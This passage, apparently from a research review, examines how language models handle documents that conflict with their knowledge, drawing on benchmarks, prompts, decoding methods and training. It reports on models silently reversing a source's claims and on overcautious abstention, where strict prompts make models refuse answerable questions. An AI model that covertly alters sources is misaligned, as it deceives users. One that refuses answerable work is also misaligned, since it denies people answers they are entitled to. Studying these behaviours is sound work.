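Steering, which means changing a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) while it runs, also increased faithfulness. Gemma-3 27B's activations differed consistently between the two versions of a document. Removing this difference in 30 hand-picked cases increased the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28. Pushing the activations along a similar direction raised faithfulness from 76.0 to 93.0 percent on 100 documents.

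These tests show that the behaviour can be changed from inside the model, but it is too early to call steering a remedy. The 30 cases all involved harmful claims, and a second scoring method found a smaller benefit. In a further test, steering about twice as strongly as the best setting made the effect collapse. The direction was associated with words like "according" at one end and "despite" and "although" at the other. It may therefore control whether the model writes like a reporter or a critic, which is narrower than a general tendency to be faithful.

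### When the model should speak up

There is a good case for models to challenge dangerous falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. A person who asks about such a story usually wants to know whether it is true, and a model that merely repeated it would do harm.

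Zahraei and colleagues agree that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. They object to a model covertly rewriting a document when someone has asked what the document says. They point out that a model can report a false claim and openly disagree with it, and that their test counts this as faithful.

This is a good answer in principle. Silently reversing a source's claim doesn't even protect people from misinformation. If a fact-checker asks for a summary of an article claiming that vaccines cause autism, and the model writes that the article found no link, the fact-checker will conclude that the article needs no correction.

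But the test also counts refusals, hedges and corrections in the next sentence as failures, even though all of these let the reader see that something is wrong. Claude's 32.3 points therefore measure how often disagreement kept it from giving a plain report, and only a small part of that was covert. The rate of silent reversal is more useful for a user worried about deception.

A better prompt would ask for a faithful summary while leaving room for disagreement:

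> Summarize what the document claims, with the same certainty as the document, even if you think it is wrong. If you disagree, say so in a separate note below the summary and label it as your own view.

This prompt allows the notes that Zahraei and colleagues' instruction banned, though they didn't test a prompt like it. If the model keeps the note separate from the summary, software that needs only the summary can discard the note.

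## When the document is false or does not apply

Instructing a model to follow a document also makes it follow a wrong one. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to pages the search had returned, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. A model that followed its documents less closely would have given better advice.

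An accurate document can also mislead. A page that correctly lists last year's fees gives the wrong answer to someone asking about this year's.

### Two benchmarks with opposite goals

Two benchmarks from 2024 differ on what a model should do with a false document. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) reward the model for following it. For part of the test, they took school science questions, had a model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, and gave the tested model a point for agreeing with that answer. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage claims that wood is magnetic, citing centuries of scientific observation and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

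In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou score models on whether they give the true answer. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document, for example by making a dose ten times too high. A model does well if it uses the document when the document is right and rejects it when its own answer is right.

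The reply "because wood is magnetic" passes the first test but would fail the second, while "because wood is buoyant" would fail the first and pass the second.

GPT-4o did badly by both standards. From memory, it answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly, but it gave the document's false answer only 47.5 percent of the time, even though the prompt told it to use only the document. In *ClashEval*, when GPT-4o knew the answer and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time. So it followed false documents too rarely for one benchmark and too often for the other. (The second paper also gives GPT-4o a "context bias" of 30.4 percent. This is exactly half of 60.8, apparently because the denominator also includes questions on which only the document was right.)

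The content of the documents probably explains some of the difference. The claim that wood is magnetic contradicts something every model has learned, while a slightly altered sports record does not look wrong. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. For example, models accepted a slightly altered name more readily than a comical one such as "Blob Lawnface".

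These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the newer models in Jeripity Venkata's test followed one-sentence false documents whenever the prompt told them to. But researchers still disagree about which behaviour to reward. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes labelling each test question with the source that should take priority. The same question would be paired in turn with a verified update, a plausible false update, a document that lacks the answer, and an explicit request to answer within a fictional document. A model would get credit for changing its answer only when the change was warranted.

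### Which source should win

An instruction's source priority determines whether the model follows the document or its own knowledge when the two disagree. The best choice depends on the task. If a contract sets a notice period of 400 days, that is the answer to a question about what the contract says, even though it may be a typing error. But someone asking how much of a drug to take needs the correct dose, even if the document gives a different one.

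For a search system, the choice depends on how often the documents are right. Pham and Tran work this out with a simple score: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Write π for the share of documents that give the right answer. Any fixed rule for choosing between the sources then has an average score of

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents)

A rule that does very well with right documents and very badly with wrong ones can't always be the best choice. In tests of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, methods that followed the document or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 points per 100 questions when the documents were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Answering from memory scored about −1, because the model was wrong slightly more often than it was right.

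A rule that scores 70 with right documents and −65 with wrong ones averages 70π − 65(1 − π), where π is the share of documents that are right. Answering from memory scores −1, so the rule does better when more than about 47 percent of the documents are right. A company searching its own current price lists is far above that threshold, but a system that searches for pages about a popular conspiracy theory may be below it.

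When a model notices a conflict between sources, it needs other evidence to decide which to trust, because the disagreement looks the same whichever source is wrong. The user often has that evidence, such as who wrote the document and when. Pham and Tran gave their estimate of π to a separate program that chooses between answers, so we can't tell from their results whether a model could use such an estimate written in the prompt.

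### Asking the model to check the passage

One safeguard is to have the model check a passage before using it. *FutureBench*, published in November 2026, tests this with six models on 3,629 questions about news events. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length for each question: one that supports the true answer, one that supports a false answer, and one that doesn't contain the answer. Each model also answered every question without a passage, to show what it already knew.

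The baseline prompt lets the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and tells it to give the answer it believes when they conflict. A second prompt, "Verify", tells the model to check whether the passage is relevant, consistent and sufficient, and to abstain if it isn't. But it also makes the passage the primary basis for the answer, and lets the model use its own knowledge only to spot obvious contradictions and unsupported claims.

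The table shows results for 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested.

| | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
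| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

The Verify prompt made every model worse in both respects. For example, o4-mini was asked whom Joe Biden had picked to lead the US health department in December 2020 and was given a false passage naming Julian Castro. It still gave the right answer, Xavier Becerra, under the baseline prompt, but answered Castro under Verify.

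The check probably failed because it tested for relevance, consistency and sufficiency, and a fluent false passage can have all three. Only a comparison with outside knowledge would show that the passage is false, and the prompt gave that knowledge a minor role. For all five models, false answers rose more on questions that the model could answer without a passage than on the others. For o4-mini, they rose by 60.4 percentage points on those questions and by 41.1 on the rest.

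Asking the model to explain itself didn't reliably reveal the conflict either. The researchers picked 31 questions about later events on which o4-mini had known the answer but given the false one under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, judge whether the passage agreed, and then answer. In 27 cases, it repeated the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict.

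With true passages, the models lost accuracy mainly by abstaining. One question was about a caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini abstained when the passage gave the real name, the America First Caucus, but accepted a passage that called it the Freedom First Caucus. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.1 made this pair of mistakes on nearly 200 questions that they had answered correctly with either passage under the baseline prompt.

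In the table, every model under Verify accepted the false passages more often than it answered correctly from the true ones. The software that screened the true passages checked only that the answer appeared in the text, not that the passage clearly supported it. If the false passages stated their answers more plainly, some of the abstentions on true passages were reasonable. No one reviewed the passages or the scoring in full, so the loss of accuracy is less certain than the rise in false answers.

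### Separating the check from the rule

To find out which part of the Verify prompt made the results worse, the researchers added two more prompts. "Passage-first" tells the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but leaves out the instruction to check. "Soft" tells the model to weigh both sources and to prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. They ran all four prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

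| | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 96.7% |

Giving the passage priority raised the rate of false answers in all five models, and Verify, which adds the check, lowered it in all five. Llama gave fewer false answers with Verify than at baseline, but for o4-mini the check removed less than 2 of the 15 points that the priority rule had added.

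This is decent evidence that the priority rule is the harmful part, but the prompts also differ in other ways. For example, Verify tells the model to abstain when the passage is insufficient, while Passage-first lets it fall back on its own knowledge. The comparison also covers only recent events, about which the models knew very little. Verify did most of its harm on older events, and nobody has tested Passage-first on those.

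Asking a model to check the passage may also introduce a priority rule that nobody intended. Two other checking prompts raised o4-mini's false answers from 82.3 percent at baseline to 89.5 and 93.0 percent. One of them tells the model to answer from the passage if it is reliable and sufficient, so a passage that passes the check overrides what the model knows, although neither prompt states this rule outright. Anyone writing such a prompt should decide what the model does when a passage seems reliable but contradicts what it knows.

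### Putting the model's knowledge first

Another prompt in *FutureBench*, "Adversarial-Aware", warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to prioritize its own knowledge. For the older events, the researchers tested it on questions that a model had answered correctly under the baseline prompt but incorrectly under Verify. Adversarial-Aware restored the correct answer in 82.5 to 98.9 percent of these cases, depending on the model. For GPT-5.1, it restored 546 of 552.

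Those figures slightly overstate the prompt's benefit, because returning to the baseline prompt would restore all of these answers by definition. A comparison with the baseline is more informative. On questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without a passage, the warning cut false answers from 33.1 to 12.9 percent. DeepSeek's rate fell from 63.2 to 29.8 percent and Llama's from 70.0 to 47.8 percent. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model. The warning was therefore well worth adding, though Llama still gave false answers to nearly half of the questions it could answer without a passage.

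The Adversarial-Aware prompt achieved much less on recent events. With it, o4-mini adopted about 25 percent of the false answers about older events but 75.2 percent of those in the 902-question set. Without a passage, the six models could answer only 1.3 to 10.0 percent of questions about events after their cutoffs. Telling a model to prefer its own knowledge has no effect when it has no answer of its own, leaving only the prompt's general warning to be careful. That warning also applies to true passages, and o4-mini's accuracy with them was 2.5 points lower than under the baseline. The researchers didn't test the other models in this way.

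General caution can reduce false answers, but it can also reduce correct ones. On all 1,802 questions about later events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted 71.6 percent of the false answers under the baseline and 60.9 percent under Verify. Of the 247 false answers that it stopped giving, 243 became abstentions and four became correct. With true passages, it abstained on 290 questions that it had previously answered correctly.

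This seriously limits any prompt that favours the model's memory, because people often supply a document precisely when the model can't know the answer. For a new event, checking the source or finding a second one will help more than rewording the instruction.

### True documents about something else

Warning a model about false information is no help when the document is true but concerns the wrong year, place or person. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions to measure how often such documents mislead models. One asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, and comes with three short documents:

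| Document | Date it refers to | Wage it gives | True? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | January 1, 1997 | $4.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Out of scope | January 1, 1998 | $5.15 | Yes | No |
| False | January 1, 1997 | $5.15 | No | Yes, wrongly |

The out-of-scope document and the false document point to the same wrong answer, so their effects are easy to compare. The model could also choose "Insufficient information". The main prompt included no instructions on how to use the documents.

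The test covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions that a model could answer correctly without a document, the out-of-scope document alone led it to the wrong answer 29.3 percent of the time, and the false document did so 75.4 percent of the time. OLMo 2 13B raised the first figure considerably, because the out-of-scope document misled it 72.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 20.6 percent for the other five models.

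Out-of-scope documents misled the models most often, 73.6 percent of the time, when the question contained a name that refers to more than one thing. Ohio, for instance, has an Adams Township in Clinton County with 2,091 people and another in Coshocton County with 790. These questions all came from one collection, so its wording or difficulty may partly explain the high rate.

Adding the right document cut errors from out-of-scope documents to 0.9 percent, but cut errors from false documents only to 21.0 percent. The false document misled models 3.9 percent of the time when it came after the right one, and 38.1 percent when it came first. A search system that lists results by relevance could therefore mislead models more often if it puts a false page at the top. In this test, though, the documents came after the question, so the first one may have had more influence because it was closer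 to the question.

In a separate test of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each document applied to the question. The models correctly identified only 62.4 percent of the out-of-scope documents, even though each one stated its year, place or subject. Even when a model classified a document as out of scope, it still gave that document's answer 20.3 percent of the time on questions it could otherwise answer. OLMo again raised the average, with the other five models between about 7 and 19 percent. The models classified documents and answered questions in separate requests, so a prompt that asks for both in one reply might do better.

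### What a stricter instruction costs

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with a context-faithful instruction. They told the models to use only evidence about the exact subject, time and conditions in the question, and not to correct it from outside knowledge. If the evidence was insufficient or contradictory, the models were to choose "Insufficient information".

The table compares the original prompt with this instruction. "Misled" means the model chose the wrong answer supported by the misleading document. In a few replies the model chose another wrong answer, so the rows don't quite add up to 100.

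| Documents supplied | Prompt | Correct | Misled | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | Original | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Out of scope | Context-faithful | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% |
| False | Original | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| False | Context-faithful | 13.9% | 69.4% | 13.2% |
| Right and out of scope | Original | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Right and out of scope | Context-faithful | 93.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
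| Right and false | Original | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| Right and false | Context-faithful | 42.3% | 12.6% | 44.5% |

When the models had only an out-of-scope document, the instruction halved their errors, but it also removed about three and a half correct answers for every misleading answer it prevented. That is a large loss if the user wants the truth, but if the user wants answers only from the document, the models were right to abstain and their earlier correct answers from memory were failures. The test makes the loss of correct answers look as large as possible because it includes only questions that the models could answer from memory. They would have had fewer correct answers to lose on other questions.

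When the model was given only a false document, the instruction barely helped. It wasn't meant to, since the document appears to apply to the question and the instruction forbids the model from correcting it.

The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse when the right document is in the prompt, because following the instruction should then give the correct answer. With the right document alone, accuracy across all 959 questions fell from 98.7 to 91.3 percent. Most of the lost answers became wrong answers rather than abstentions, which rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. Two Qwen models accounted for much of the decline, scoring 77.9 and 81.3 percent, while the other four models scored between 93 and 99.4 percent. The longer instruction may have confused some small models that had to reply with a single letter. Larger models might not lose accuracy this way, but the result is a good reason to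 test an instruction on ordinary documents as well as misleading ones.

Ming and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop in accuracy in larger models. They told models to reply "conflict" if the documents contained conflicting answers. When the documents didn't conflict, adding this instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 percent.

When the right and false documents appeared together, the instruction called for abstention. The models abstained on an average of 44.5 percent of these questions, but the rate varied widely. Gemma 3 12B abstained on 99.4 percent and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7.2 percent.

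### Counting errors and abstentions together

A model that abstained on every question would have an error rate of zero, so reports should give the shares of correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Reports should also count abstentions separately for questions that the documents answer and questions that they don't.

*MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, shows why that last distinction matters. When strictly instructed to refuse unsupported questions, the system refused all ten questions that the reports couldn't answer, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 that they could. In about half of these mistaken refusals, the search had found at least one relevant passage, and the paper attributes these to the strict instruction. But the search had found all the relevant passages in only one case per run, so the system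 may sometimes have had too little information to answer. Less strict versions refused fewer answerable questions but also gave fewer clean refusals when the reports had no answer.

A scorer could label a hedged reply, such as "the reports do not say, but it is probably 2024", as either an abstention or an unsupported answer. *MARO* describes a version of the system that looks suitably cautious under the first label and overconfident under the second. It is better to give hedges their own category.

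A single score can combine these outcomes if the penalty for an error is specified. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scoring as Pham and Tran, which subtracts one point for an error, and also reports coverage, the share of questions that the model answered. With a one-point penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the penalty is c points, the threshold becomes c / (1 + c). For example, if a wrong answer to a legal question does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

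The following invented results are for two prompts on the same 100 questions, 85 of which the supplied documents answer:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 50 | −10 |
| Strict prompt | 40 | 8 | 52 | 48% | 32 | 8 |

The strict prompt cuts the error rate from 20 to 8 percent, but it loses 30 correct answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. With this prompt the model abstained on 52 questions, and only 15 questions had no answer in the documents, so at least 37 of the abstentions were unnecessary. The two prompts are equally useful when an error does 2.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Someone searching old meeting notes would probably prefer the ordinary prompt, while someone checking drug doses would probably prefer the strict one.

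## Prompts compared with changes to decoding and training

Besides rewording the prompt, developers who control a model can change how it chooses each word, which is called decoding, or train it further so that it follows documents without special wording. Papers that propose such methods often report large gains, but few compare the method with a strict instruction to use only the document.

### Amplifying the document's effect on each word

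At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which computes these scores twice, once with the document in the prompt and once with only the question. It then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

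The setting α controls how much the method exaggerates the document's effect on the model's predictions, and a value of 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for tasks with knowledge conflicts and to 0.5 for summarization.

In their example, the document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, Meta's LLaMA still answered "Two". These invented scores show how the method could correct this, with α set to 1:

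| Next word | Score with document | Score without document | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2 × 4.0 − 5.0 = 3.0 |
| Three | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2 × 3.5 − 2.0 = 5.0 |

The document lowers the score of "Two" by 1 and raises that of "Three" by 1.5, which isn't quite enough to change the answer. The method applies the same shift a second time, which would raise the probability of "Three" from 38 to 88 percent if these were the only two words.

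On passages with swapped answers, context-aware decoding raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. But this was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent, and its score on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5 to 82.5. FLAN-T5 had also trained on Natural Questions, the source of these passages, so it had less to gain. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a better prompt would have helped either model as much.

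### Decoding against a strict instruction

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) retested context-aware decoding on six newer open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 out of 100 on passages that contradict known facts, but lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary, accurate passages.

The loss on accurate passages follows from the formula. Context-aware decoding favours words that the document makes more probable, but a document can barely raise the probability of an answer that was already nearly certain without it, so other words from the passage can score higher. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked who plays Zoey in *I Love You, Man*, with a passage that included "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", it answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary decoding and "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

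Lee and colleagues propose a version that compares the real prompt with two altered prompts. The first tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The second keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with an unrelated one. Each comparison has its own strength setting. This version gained 7.2 points on the contradicting passages and 0.8 on the ordinary ones.

They also tried a strict instruction, which told the models to answer "using only the passage, even if the passage contradicts what you know". The table gives average scores on passages with swapped answers and on *FaithEval*'s passages of invented evidence, such as the one about magnetic wood.

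| | Swapped answers | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 56.9 | 63.6 |
| Strict instruction | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary instruction, new decoding | 64.9 | 70.0 |
| Strict instruction, new decoding | 66.8 | 72.1 |

This is good evidence that changing decoding can achieve something that one sensible instruction does not. A better instruction might narrow the gap, since Dinh Ho and colleagues found large differences between ten wordings on models of this size. The first column also gives partial credit for overlapping words, which favours short answers, and the decoding methods shortened Mistral's usual full sentences. The new method still did best when only exact matches counted.

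They also measured how much less probable the model's original answer became when they reversed the instruction or replaced the passage. Replacing the passage typically had 22 times the effect of reversing the instruction, measured in log-probability. But the instruction had more effect when the passage contradicted the model's remembered answer, which is when users need it. When the passage agreed with that answer, the effect of reversing the instruction was 59 percent smaller, while the effect of replacing the passage was only 31 percent smaller.

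### Training on faithful and stubborn answers

Bi and colleagues hold that prompts and decoding methods don't improve the model itself, so they trained it to prefer answers that follow the document. Their method, Context-DPO, is a form of the preference training described earlier. (DPO stands for direct preference optimization.) The training pairs come from ConFiQA, a benchmark they built as follows:

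1. Collect facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, such as that the film *Gully Boy* comes from India.
2. Have GPT-4 write a description of about 100 words that includes the fact.
3. Replace the answer throughout the description, so that the film comes from the United States.
4. Have GPT-4 write a question about one fact or a chain of up to four.
5. Use templates to write a faithful answer based on the altered facts and a stubborn answer based on the real ones.

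ConFiQA has 6,000 single-step questions, 6,000 multi-step questions with one altered fact, and 6,000 multi-step questions with every fact altered. One question asks for the currency of the country that *Gully Boy* comes from. The faithful answer gives the film's country as the United States and the currency as the dollar, while the stubborn answer gives India and the rupee.

Training then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

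loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P(faithful) / P₀(faithful) ) − log( P(stubborn) / P₀(stubborn) ) ] )

P is the probability the model in training gives to an answer when shown the document and the question, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the original. When training starts, P equals P₀ and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling the probability of the faithful answer and halving that of the stubborn one lowers the loss to 0.22. Training therefore raises the probability of the faithful answer relative to the stubborn one.

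The table shows how often four models followed the document on single-step questions. "Opinion plus instruction" is the prompt with Bob as narrator, and the trained models had no special prompt.

| | Base prompt | Opinion plus instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 74.3% |

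Training produced larger gains than the prompt on every model, but the prompt alone achieved about two thirds of the training gain on Qwen2 and about half on Llama 2 and Mistral.

Llama 3 is the exception, and a good example of why the memorization ratio is not enough on its own. The prompt lowered its ratio from 55.3 to 48.2 percent, even though the model also followed the document less often. Remembered answers fell from 44.3 to 30.3 percent, while replies that counted as neither answer rose from about 20 to 37 percent.

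Every percentage reported for this prompt is a whole number of thirds, which suggests that each comes from only 300 questions. In a sample of that size, the drop from 35.8 to 32.7 percent could easily be chance. But the prompt also made Llama 3 follow the document less often on both kinds of multi-step question, so the problem is probably real:

| | One fact altered: base | Prompt | Trained | All facts altered: base | Prompt | Trained |
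|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 38.8% | 50.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.6% | 24.0% | 54.6% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 33.0% | 48.7% | 14.1% | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 21.7% | 43.3% | 61.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% | 54.9% |

On Llama 2, training improved on the prompt by only about two points. Even after training, the models failed to follow the document on roughly 40 to 50 percent of multi-step questions.

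### How much of the training advantage is real

The trained models had an advantage over the prompts because their training questions were made in the same way as the test questions. Bi and colleagues also tested both methods on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, where Qwen2 gave the document's answer 87.0 percent of the time with the prompt and 92.5 percent after training. The gap was 5.5 points, compared with 16.3 on ConFiQA.

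That test used looser scoring, though, because it counted a reply that named both answers as following the document. Training had a clearer advantage in removing the remembered answer, which appeared in 25.5 percent of Qwen2's replies with the prompt and 13.2 percent after training.

A later test shows how much results on ConFiQA depend on the set-up. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, counted a reply as correct if it contained the document's answer. By this measure, Llama 3 8B scored 69.7 percent on the single-step questions with no extra training, the same figure Bi and colleagues report for the model after training. Across all three kinds of question, Context-DPO raised the model's score from 58.2 to 72.9 percent, about half the gain in the original paper.

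Bi and colleagues didn't use the best available prompts either. Their printed template for "opinion plus instruction" includes Bob and his opinion but no separate instruction, and they didn't try instructing the model to follow the passage even when the passage is wrong.

Some of the passages are also damaged. In the altered description of *Gully Boy*, the phrase "Set in the streets of Mumbai" became "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the software treated "in" as an abbreviation of India. The passage still describes a Hindi-language film about Mumbai, so a model whose answer casts doubt on the film's American origin isn't relying only on memory. Training may partly teach models to ignore such signs.

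All the models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024. The commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested in 2026 always followed a one-sentence false document when told to use only that document, which leaves little for training to improve in such simple cases.

### What the training does with false documents

The Context-DPO figures measure how often models repeat false statements, so the trained models do follow falsehoods more readily on documents like those in ConFiQA. To check whether the training had harmed the models' knowledge, Bi and colleagues gave them a standard multiple-choice test of truthfulness without documents. Scores changed by about two points at most, so the models could still recognize true answers about as well as before. This doesn't show that they would use that knowledge to reject a bad document.

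The effect of Context-DPO training also failed to carry over to a different kind of false document. Si and colleagues tested the trained models on *FaithEval*, where the correct response is to accept the passage's invented evidence. After training, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 52.0 to 37.5 percent, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 56.1 to 45.7 percent. The scoring used keywords, so some of the drop may be due to a change in how the models phrased their answers. Still, a model trained on short altered descriptions may not follow longer arguments for a false claim.

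A prompt is easier to undo than training. A user can change the instruction between a question about a leaflet's contents and one about the right dose. A model trained to follow documents tends to do so for both questions unless another instruction overrides that training.

### Training with rewards

Si and colleagues' own method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more probable. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 questions with passages based on Wikidata. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps to reach it, some are mixed with unrelated passages, and some state a false fact.

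The model writes its reasoning, then a full answer in sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The model earns one point if the short answer matches the expected one and another if the output follows the format. To score the full answer, the method replaces the passage with it and prompts the model with the question again. If the model then finds the right short answer, the full answer earns a point too.

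This last reward solved a problem that arose when Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers. The model began copying pieces of the passage even when asked for a summary or a full explanation. Its quality score on such tasks was 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 with all three rewards.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The summaries were of ordinary news articles, so they don't show how the model would handle a document that contradicts what it learned in training.

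| | Untrained | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2% | 72.9% | 80.9% |
| *FaithEval* | 52.0% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| Summaries with every statement supported | 64.2% | 65.2% | 74.4% |

CANOE improves results on more tasks than Context-DPO does, and its gains don't come mainly from training on false passages. When the researchers replaced those passages with true ones, the average on short-answer tasks fell from 73.1 to 67.8 percent, still far above the untrained model's 51.9. A developer uneasy about teaching a model to accept false documents could therefore leave them out and keep most of the benefit.

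The main comparison includes other training methods and larger models, but no model with a strict prompt. It therefore shows that CANOE is better than Context-DPO on these tasks, without showing how much CANOE adds to a well-worded prompt.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, to make a model reject incorrect documents. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, has the model answer each question several times with the document and several times without it, and rewards correct answers. When the answers given without the document turn out better, the method also makes the model more likely to give them with the document present.

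The paper tests this on the ConFiQA questions in which every fact is altered, but it scores the true answer as correct, so a reply that Bi and colleagues would count as right is counted as wrong here. With the document and an ordinary prompt, the model was right 8.1 percent of the time. That rose to 25.8 percent without the document, and to 37.3 percent with the document after training. Leaving out the document would therefore have brought more than half of the improvement, though a user would need to know that the document was wrong. The training also included practice in answering from memory, which may be why the trained model did better with the document than the original model did without it.

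The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the documents are right. That makes this kind of training attractive for a search system that should give true answers, but the wrong choice for extracting the terms of an unusual contract.

### Accurate, conflicting and irrelevant documents together

Researchers designed most of these methods for one kind of document and tested them mainly on that kind. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models, using accurate, conflicting and irrelevant documents. For prompting, they wrote or generated 12 prompts for each set of questions and used a separate sample to choose the best one for each model.

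The other techniques were:

- training the model on a mixture of documents;
- having the model check the document's relevance and its own answer, then revise;
- two decoding methods descended from context-aware decoding;
- two ways of suppressing attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words.

The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions. For accurate and conflicting documents, the score is the share of replies that gave the document's answer. For irrelevant documents, it is the share that repeated the answer the model gave without any document.

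| | Accurate | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 76.2% | 65.0% | 31.0% | 57.4% |
| Best of 12 prompts | 75.8% | 66.7% | 29.1% | 57.2% |
| Further training | 59.6% | 52.7% | 48.1% | 53.5% |
| Checking and revising | 66.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% | 63.9% |
| Decoding for conflicts | 76.2% | 60.1% | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| Decoding for irrelevant text | 76.3% | 62.1% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
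| Suppressing heads linked to memory | 75.3% | 64.4% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Suppressing heads linked to the document | 76.4% | 66.1% | 30.9% | 57.8% |

Prompting scored highest with conflicting documents, but it beat the default by less than two points. Four of the other six methods had a higher average than prompting, mainly because of their scores in the third column, which measures resistance to distraction, not context-faithfulness. A user who wants answers only from the document would want the model to abstain in that test, but abstaining counts as a failure unless the model had also abstained without a document.

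No technique did best across all models and documents. On average, most techniques that improved results with one kind of document worsened them with another. Hagström and colleagues found that prompting avoided the largest losses and required few resources, which they consider a good reason to use it in practice.

A method's benefit can depend on the starting model. On Natural Questions, for example, further training raised the average score of all five base models but lowered that of all three instruction-tuned models that received it. This was ordinary training on example answers, so the result may not apply to Context-DPO or CANOE, which the benchmark doesn't include.

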